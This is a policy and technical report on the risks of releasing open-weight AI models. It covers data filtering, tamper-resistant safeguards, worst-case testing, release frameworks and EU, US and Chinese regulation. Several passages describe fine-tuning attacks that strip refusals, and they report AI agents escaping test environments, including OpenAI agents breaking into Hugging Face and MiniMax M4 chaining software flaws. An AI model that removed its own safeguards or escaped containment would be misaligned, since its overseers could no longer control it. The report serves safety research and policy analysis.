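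Hugging Face's experience doesn't contradict Amodei's doubts, because it concerns cybersecurity and his doubts concern biological viruses. Wide access could help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology. For cyberattacks, the most useful measurement would be the share of newly discovered software flaws that users fix before anyone exploits them. If that share rises in the year or two after models like GLM-5.3 become available, the case for openness gets stronger. If it falls, and investigators find open models on the attackers' machines, Amodei's doubts apply to software too.

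For biology, a larger trial could repeat the experiment with harmless organisms, current open models that don't refuse requests, and both novices and trained biologists. A parallel trial could measure how much time the same models save people who develop tests, treatments and vaccines. Amodei would be right to worry if the models made participants much more successful while countermeasures still took a year or more to reach the public. If even trained people gained little, or if countermeasures became much faster to deploy, the case for treating biology differently would be weaker.

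## Testing and safeguards before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before release, because it can't apply filters, account bans or corrections to downloaded copies. It can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, look for safeguards that survive further training, test what a skilled attacker could do with the model, and give defenders access before everyone else. The evidence is strongest for filtering training data, but much of it comes from small models and concerns biology.

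### Filtering the training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and later safety training tends to suppress dangerous knowledge rather than erase it. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, an attacker has to train the model on that subject, not just bypass the safety training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter had two stages:

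1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on risky biology, and a program searched all the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, judged the rest. It let through harmless texts that happened to mention pathogens, for example, and rejected those it scored as dangerous.

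The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filter took a day and a half on 80 H100s. By the rule of six, training one of these models on 550 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about ten days on the same chips at the speed DeepSeek achieved. The filter therefore takes a larger share of the time than of the computation, but a developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

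O'Brien and colleagues compared a model trained on all the text with two trained on filtered text. The "strong filter" removed every document that the word search caught, without using the classifier. This took out 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the selected text used at the end of pre-training. The "weak filter" treated the general text the same way but used the classifier on the selected text, so it removed only 5.0% of the selected text. Both filters were designed to err towards removing too much.

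The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models scored much lower on this test but did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training did.

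That is a large improvement, but training a model this size on 300 million tokens takes only 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about ten hours on one H100, which would cost $20. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, likewise estimate that attacks lasting thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Collecting enough suitable text could be harder than paying for the chips, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

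An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. A model with a search tool could find that information itself. It might search badly, as people do in fields they don't know, but Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this in large models. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text, helped against documents supplied in the prompt. However, none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

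Results from other filtering studies are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole scientific field seems to give lasting protection, while removing toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. Filtering had little effect in gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about what they remove for outsiders to work out why. Larger models may need stricter filters, because they can learn from fewer examples and may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until after pre-training, and repeating the run could take months.

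Filtering pre-training data is probably least suited to preventing hacking, the danger with the most evidence. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so removing it would make the model worse for both. GLM-5.3 also improved at writing exploits through post-training, with no change to its base model.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Researchers have also tried to protect models after pre-training. Some use "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to erase knowledge of a subject from a finished model. Others simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that those attacks work less well. The aim is to make removing the safeguard so slow and expensive that an attacker might as well train another model.

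Researchers test such a safeguard by training the protected model further on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and regularly checking how often it gives harmful answers. They also test its general abilities, since an attacker gains little from a model that stops refusing but can no longer reason.

How well a safeguard holds up in testing depends heavily on how hard the researchers try to break it. It can look strong because they chose a poor learning rate or stopped early. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of new safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such comparisons fairer by testing many settings for each combination of its 21 open-weight models and nine types of attack.

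Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four open-weight models by continuing the same attack for three passes through the harmful data. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it had been at release, though this includes even slight increases. At the highest learning rate, the protected versions of Llama 3.1 became almost as harmful as the unprotected one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities.

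The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more pessimistic assessment, in which a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistance methods within minutes. Developers have also made little use of these methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open models of Google, Meta or xAI.

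Safeguards also matter more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measured biochemical and hacking abilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The difference was greater in larger models. The safeguards in a downloaded copy also stay fixed after release, while attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as the model is worth using.

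### Modules that a developer can remove

A filtered model is equally ignorant for everyone. A laboratory that develops vaccines may need the virology that the developer removed, and training a second large model for it would be very expensive. Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" for this reason. With the software company AE Studio, it has worked on a method that stores each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. It works as follows:

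1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model reads virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token.
3. The software then adjusts the virology module more often than the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module.
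4. On ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
5. After training, the developer deletes any module whose subject it wants to remove.

A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and give vetted laboratories the complete model. With four modules, one training run could produce sixteen versions, because each module can be kept or removed.

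Roland and colleagues tested the method on an 800-million-parameter model, which they trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. They measured knowledge of a subject by comparison with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the subject equally well ÷ its full training

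A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. Deleting a module lowered this ratio nearly as much as never training on the subject, and hardly affected performance on general text. The removal also largely withstood retraining on the subject, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method recovered nearly all of its knowledge of the subject.

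A developer can do much the same with LoRA by training a base model on filtered text, training a separate adapter for each sensitive subject, and publishing only the base. This worked about as well as GRAM in the main tests, but switching on several adapters at once made the model worse, while GRAM's modules worked well together. GRAM also handled missing labels better. When the researchers removed labels from half the training data, it isolated the sensitive subjects better than even filtering did, because unlabelled virology text still mostly changed the virology module.

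In Anthropic's July 2026 statement of its position on open-weight models, Dario Amodei cited this work as a possible way to make them safer. Anthropic helped develop the method but doesn't use it in its products, and Roland and colleagues call it preliminary. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. They also haven't yet worked out how to train a model built this way to follow instructions. The larger the model, the further deleting a module left it behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject, but larger models still knew more about that subject than smaller ones did. A user could presumably also supply the missing information in a prompt, as with a filtered model.

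### Testing for the worst case

The developer of a closed model can test it with its filters and refusals in place, because customers will use it that way. An open-weight model can be run without its safeguards. Most people who download it couldn't remove them themselves, but one skilled team can do it and share the result. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs to know what a skilled team could turn it into, even if the developer is mainly worried about less skilled people.

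In a worst-case test, testers first train the model to stop refusing requests, because otherwise they can't tell whether it was unable to do a task or declined to. They then train it further on the dangerous subject, give it suitable tools and compare its performance with that of models already available. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it to test for misuse before release.

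METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method but not its decision to release the model. METR wanted to know what results would have led OpenAI to rate the model's abilities "High", OpenAI's threshold for serious danger. It found that OpenAI had published no clear criteria, and OpenAI said it relied on "a holistic process". Petropoulos and colleagues complain that OpenAI made the decision by its own standards and without outside oversight, and METR's limited role largely supports this complaint. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

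Some of the differences in OpenAI's results were also small. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. When models and experts score so similarly, the test can't show much about which models are safe to release.

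Zhang argues that testers should also state in advance what kind of attacker they assume, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Testers can infer little about a funded group with a year and a laboratory from a result for a lone student with a week and a laptop. If developers described attackers in the same way, others could compare their tests.

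Even careful tests find only the capabilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, and someone may later find a better way to train it or connect it to better tools. Developers of closed models have a similar problem. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. But if Anthropic finds it misjudged such a model, it can still restrict access.

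Few developers of open models test them in a way that takes these problems into account. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, sets four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning evaluation that covers the particular risks of open weights. The review covered 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they never published, but outsiders can't rely on those. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes worst-case testing as uncommon, and adds that researchers don't yet know how to do it rigorously.

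### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without publishing the weights. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and API access widened later. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it finished its safety evaluations and security work, eWeek reported. A timeline in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 among August's open releases, which fits that plan.

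Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay on safety grounds. The two-week delay was about as long as usual for a Chinese developer, but Zhipu gave a different reason for it and used the time differently.

Until the weights are public, the developer can cancel the release if a test goes badly. The delay before release also gives defenders some warning. With its announcement, Zhipu published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The projects' maintainers could start fixing them before anyone could download the model.

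But two weeks is a short head start. If a flaw takes a month to find and fix, even users who install the patch immediately will be exposed for about two weeks. Defenders who already had access to stronger closed models had a much longer head start, which probably helped them more than Zhipu's delay did. The extra security work didn't make the safeguards durable either, since Anthropic's researchers later bypassed them in most attempts using simple techniques.

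A longer or more restricted first stage could achieve more. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that in high-risk fields, some weights might be available only to verified users. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the same three researchers argue that developers should not release a capable model openly unless they have credible evidence that they can control its risks.

Casper and colleagues also consider technical forms of partial release. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers. Users would then need a connection to those servers for every token, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

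### The framework of Concordia AI and Zhipu

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu published rules for deciding when to release weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, assess a release along four dimensions:

- Deployment environment (E) covers where and how people will use the model, and what oversight exists there. With open weights, this can be almost anywhere.
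- Threat source (T) covers who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- Enabling capability (C) is what the model makes possible. For an open-weight model, this means what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, not how it behaves as released.
- Societal resilience (R) is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or screening of DNA orders.

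A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Because open weights make the environment less controlled and widen the range of possible attackers, an open model crosses the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Two equally capable models can therefore belong in different zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
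| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety measures |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer an API while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

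The developer places the model in a zone by overall judgement, because the framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions. It also doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be for open models. Two developers could therefore follow it honestly and reach opposite decisions. Resilience is especially hard to judge. Tse and colleagues say that the same model can be acceptable in one society and not in another, but published weights are available to every society at once, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared ones.

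For a model in the yellow zone, staged release limits the risk only until the final stage, when everyone can download the weights. The model should therefore move to green before that stage, either because the test results were reassuring or because defences have improved. Otherwise, staged release only delays a risk that is too high for unrestricted release under the framework.

In other respects, the framework is stricter than most developers' current practice. It calls for worst-case testing before release, and for the most intensive testing and outside audits when an open model surpasses the best closed ones. It also calls for developers to review whether a series of small increases in risk has added up to a large one.

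Zhipu helped write the framework, which applies to its own releases, and three of the eight contributors work there. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but doesn't specify which zone the model belonged in or which test results would have stopped the release. Concordia AI, which describes itself as independent, was Zhipu's partner on the document. Zhipu's involvement does make it more likely that at least one major open developer will use the framework, and outsiders can now hold Zhipu's next release to it.

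The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which a model acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. So far, the best-known escapes from test environments have involved closed models, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI could shut down its agents, while the developer of an open-weight model could not shut down copies on other people's machines.

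## Rules on releasing weights

Zhipu AI follows its framework voluntarily, and competitors can ignore it. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but many of the rules it could use stop working once the weights are public.

### Where law can act

A government can regulate an open model when a developer trains it, when the developer publishes the weights, when a company hosts it and when someone uses it.

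| Point | Examples of rules | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limits on access to chips, or duties above a set amount of computation | None on the published model, though they can affect the next one |
| Release | Testing before publication, or export licences for weights | None, because the copies stay in circulation |
| Hosting | Duties to identify customers, watch for misuse or remove a model | They work for companies within the law's reach, but not for private servers |
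| Use | Laws against hacking, bans in government offices, duties to disclose | They work if the authorities can find the user |

Hosting rules are most useful for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), in November 2026 the US ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users. If everyone who rents out large servers had the same duty, governments could find out who was running a model like Kimi K3, though not what they were doing with it.

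Laws on use are almost the only option left for regulating models that fit on a laptop. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that from 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The ban can apply to a company that sells such a system as an app. However, it is part of the AI Act, which mostly leaves private use to other laws. Police would have to find someone who adapts an open image model at home, then use criminal law to prosecute them.

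### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act places four basic duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

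The exemption makes sense because people who have the weights and architecture can work out much of what the documentation would contain, but not what the model was trained on. The two duties about data therefore remain. The Act requires much less than the Open Source AI Definition, under which developers must also release the training code and a detailed account of the data.

The Act is fairly strict about licences. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. GLM-5.2's MIT licence qualifies. Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify, because large hosting companies need Moonshot AI's consent.

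The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is among the most capable models and could cause harm on a large scale. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

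Openness can reasonably replace paperwork, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a model's abilities. The Act's preamble adds that developers may find it harder to comply after an open release, so early notice is especially valuable for these models. Some of the duties also don't suit open weights. A developer can't report incidents on machines it can't monitor, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once it has published them.

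### Two models near the line

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk and denies it the open-source exemption. Its licence would disqualify it anyway, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use the model. Meta released the model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply.

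Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the threshold is less certain. The rule of six puts its pre-training at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold, but the true multiplier could be from 5 to 8, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The Act also counts post-training and the computation used to generate training data. The missing 3% is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 240,000 GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, which would cost less than $500,000. DeepSeek trained several specialist models for V4 before combining them, so the full total is probably above the threshold, though only DeepSeek has the records to confirm this.

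The threshold is also becoming a worse guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, is well below the threshold. Llama 3.1 is far above it, but newer open models trained with much less computation outperform Llama 3.1. If methods keep improving, the Commission will have to rely more on its power to add models individually.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with turnover below €500 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million, a large sum for a start-up that gives its models away.

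The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. This ends access to a closed model there, but if the model is open, the order stops only the developer and hosting companies in Europe from offering it.

So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Critics in Europe complain about the pace and the resources, according to *The EU AI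 Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Open models are easier for a small team to examine in one respect. The Office can download the weights and test them without the developer's help, and renting enough chips to run K3 costs about $576 a day. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off. Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the law may cover even models that are never released. A developer that publishes a small model and keeps a stronger one for itself therefore can't assume that the stronger one is outside the law.

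### American policy from 2024 to 2026

The United States has no comparable law. In 2023, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. In its July 2024 report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency found too little evidence to judge the added risk and advised the government to monitor models instead of restricting them. It suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, since open models were likely to gain similar abilities within months or years.

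That advice depends on how much warning governments get. Organisations that commented at the time mostly estimated that open models lagged closed ones by six to 18 months. Estimates for 2026 range from two to eight months. A government that sees a dangerous ability appear in a closed model now has less time to collect evidence, write a rule and put it into effect.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness. It left the decision to release weights to developers and directed federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, partly so that American ones could become global standards. It also called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable AI models for national security risks.

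In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes officials deciding which companies get new models, although it also quotes a White House official's denial that the White House approves private companies' releases.

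It isn't clear what this means for open weights. In August, *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch, reported that open weights were outside the review and called this a strange place to draw the line. By October the government still hadn't published the framework, and Conner lists which models it covers among the open questions.

Exempting open models would be odd, because the government can ask a closed developer to restrict a model after launch but can act on an open model only in the weeks before publication. But the best American open model in early December was nearly six months behind the best closed ones, so officials have probably already seen stronger models. If the review did cover open weights, a 30-day wait would be two to three times as long as Chinese developers usually wait between announcing a model and publishing it.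 An American developer could still sell access in the meantime if the government allowed it.

### Plans to discourage Chinese models

American officials have considered restricting Chinese models for more than a year. In 2025, the Commerce Department looked at putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on developers that had copied American models. None had been put on the list over their open models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou,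 2026).

Adding a company to the Entity List probably would not stop Americans from using its open weights, although American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* says that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the company's technology. The list controls what people send to a listed company, and someone who downloads published files from an American website sends it nothing. A listing might still deter cautious companies. The Commerce Department can act more directly against foreign technology in American supply chains, as it did in 2024 when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software.

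In November, officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, as Reuters reports in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, but says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and the government had not yet restricted Chinese models or punished their developers. A disclosure rule would work even though the weights are public, but it would mainly affect companies with a reputation to protect.

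In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that Chinese open models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They recommend further steps, starting with building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations run.

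The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 and which later cost billions of dollars to replace. The comparison is only partly right, because network equipment is expensive to physically replace and depends on its maker for updates, whereas a company can run downloaded weights with no connection to the developer and replace them with another model. Switching models still takes work, since software has to be rewritten and retested. The committees also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, a concern that doesn't depend on how hard it is to switch.

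### China's support for open release

In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as an unconditional endorsement of open weights, because Xi also called for security and control, and similar phrases about openness date back to a 2017 plan. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. The government could easily stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it evidently did not consider K3 or GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk.

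Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the Chinese government's mind, because the state watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. Webster gave this view on 17 August, just before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits than its predecessor.

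Officials were already looking at limits. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described meetings about this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. On 16 October, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive state data. Restrictions would apply to a large model that meets any of three tests, according to an account linked to state television, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026):

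- It took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Models will probably exceed the parameter limit long before they reach the computation limit. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the first limit, but Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the second, 10²⁶ FLOP. Parameter count is a poor measure of ability in mixture-of-experts models because most parameters are inactive for any given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could be restricted only through the ranking.

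However, the draft is lenient towards open release. It doesn't cover models already public, and developers who publish new ones would get automatic licences, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports. Selling access through an API doesn't count as exporting technology. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that nearly all open releases could go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The television account wrote in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to release models openly.

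A similar American rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. China's draft differs by requiring developers to register before they publish. The state would know about each release in advance and could refuse a licence later without building a new system.

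Developers are becoming more cautious voluntarily, or perhaps in anticipation of new rules. In December, MiniMax announced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, and said that it had restricted some abilities in the public version and would offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), the company found that M4 could break published encryption schemes and chain software flaws to escape from a test environment. DeepSeek published a policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, which presents these steps as responsible conduct. The steps are the clearest sign so far that Chinese developers may begin to withhold some of what they build.

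### The July 2026 dispute

The threat of a ban on Chinese models led to a public argument among American companies. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed an open letter, published as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let more organisations build with AI, lower prices through competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government for shared datasets and tests and for more computing for researchers and start-ups, and they oppose "premature restrictions".

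OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the open letter supporting open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 a day later, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

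Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter, is less opposed to it than the missing signature suggests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, or an authoritarian government that secretly trains a powerful model for its army.

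| Question | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Against | Against |
| Chips | More computing for start-ups and researchers; nothing on exports | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted rules against unlawful extraction | Act against extraction on an industrial scale |
| Testing | Rigorous testing, with protections tied to demonstrated harm | Mandatory before release for all sufficiently capable models |
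| Wide access | Helps defenders | May help attackers at least as much |

The main disagreement is over who must provide evidence. The letter's approach would require the government to have evidence of harm before it restricted a release, while Amodei's would require the developer of a capable model to have test results before publishing it. Waiting for evidence of harm is often reasonable for software that a company can recall, but it is harder to defend for weights, which can't be recalled once the evidence appears. The value of testing before release depends on the quality of the tests, however, and few developers yet know how to test an open model for the worst case.

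### Who would profit

Most signatories gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that many organisations that run open models themselves buy Nvidia's chips because, unlike Google or Amazon, they don't design their own. Microsoft earns money from hosting, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that need cheap models. None of the original 25 sold access to a leading closed model.

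Free models put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices just as both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies warning policymakers about powerful open models, but OpenAI signed the letter. Signing has little downside for OpenAI because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei's positions fit that description only partly. He opposes a ban on Chinese models, though it would have helped Anthropic more directly than anything he proposes. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke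 the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. However, a large company can still benefit from strict rules if its competitors find them harder to meet.

The same test can also be harder for an open model to pass. Anthropic could show that Claude refuses dangerous requests with its filters on. Zhipu would have to show that GLM-5.3 is safe after someone has removed its refusals, and nobody yet knows how to make refusals permanent. A rule that treats open and closed models alike could therefore keep capable open models off the market while allowing closed ones with the same abilities. That would favour Anthropic, but it would also reflect a difference in risk. The capture argument would be much stronger if a rule required paperwork that only a big company could afford, or covered models with no dangerous abilities.

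### Would mandatory testing ban small developers?

Suppose a thorough test, with worst-case fine-tuning and outside experts, costs $2 million. Ai2 spent about $2.75 million on computing to train Olmo 3, so the test would raise that cost by nearly three quarters and might well end such projects. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP spends about $16 million on the final run at DeepSeek's speed and prices. If final runs take 10–23% of its research computing, as Denain and Wu estimated for three companies, it spends $70 million to $160 million on research computing in total, and the test would add only 1–3%.

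The effect on small developers therefore depends mostly on where the threshold is. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so Olmo and Apertus should be exempt for now. But he wants to define the threshold by ability, and small models keep gaining abilities that once required large ones. A fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller developers every year, while one that rises with the best models will exempt some models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

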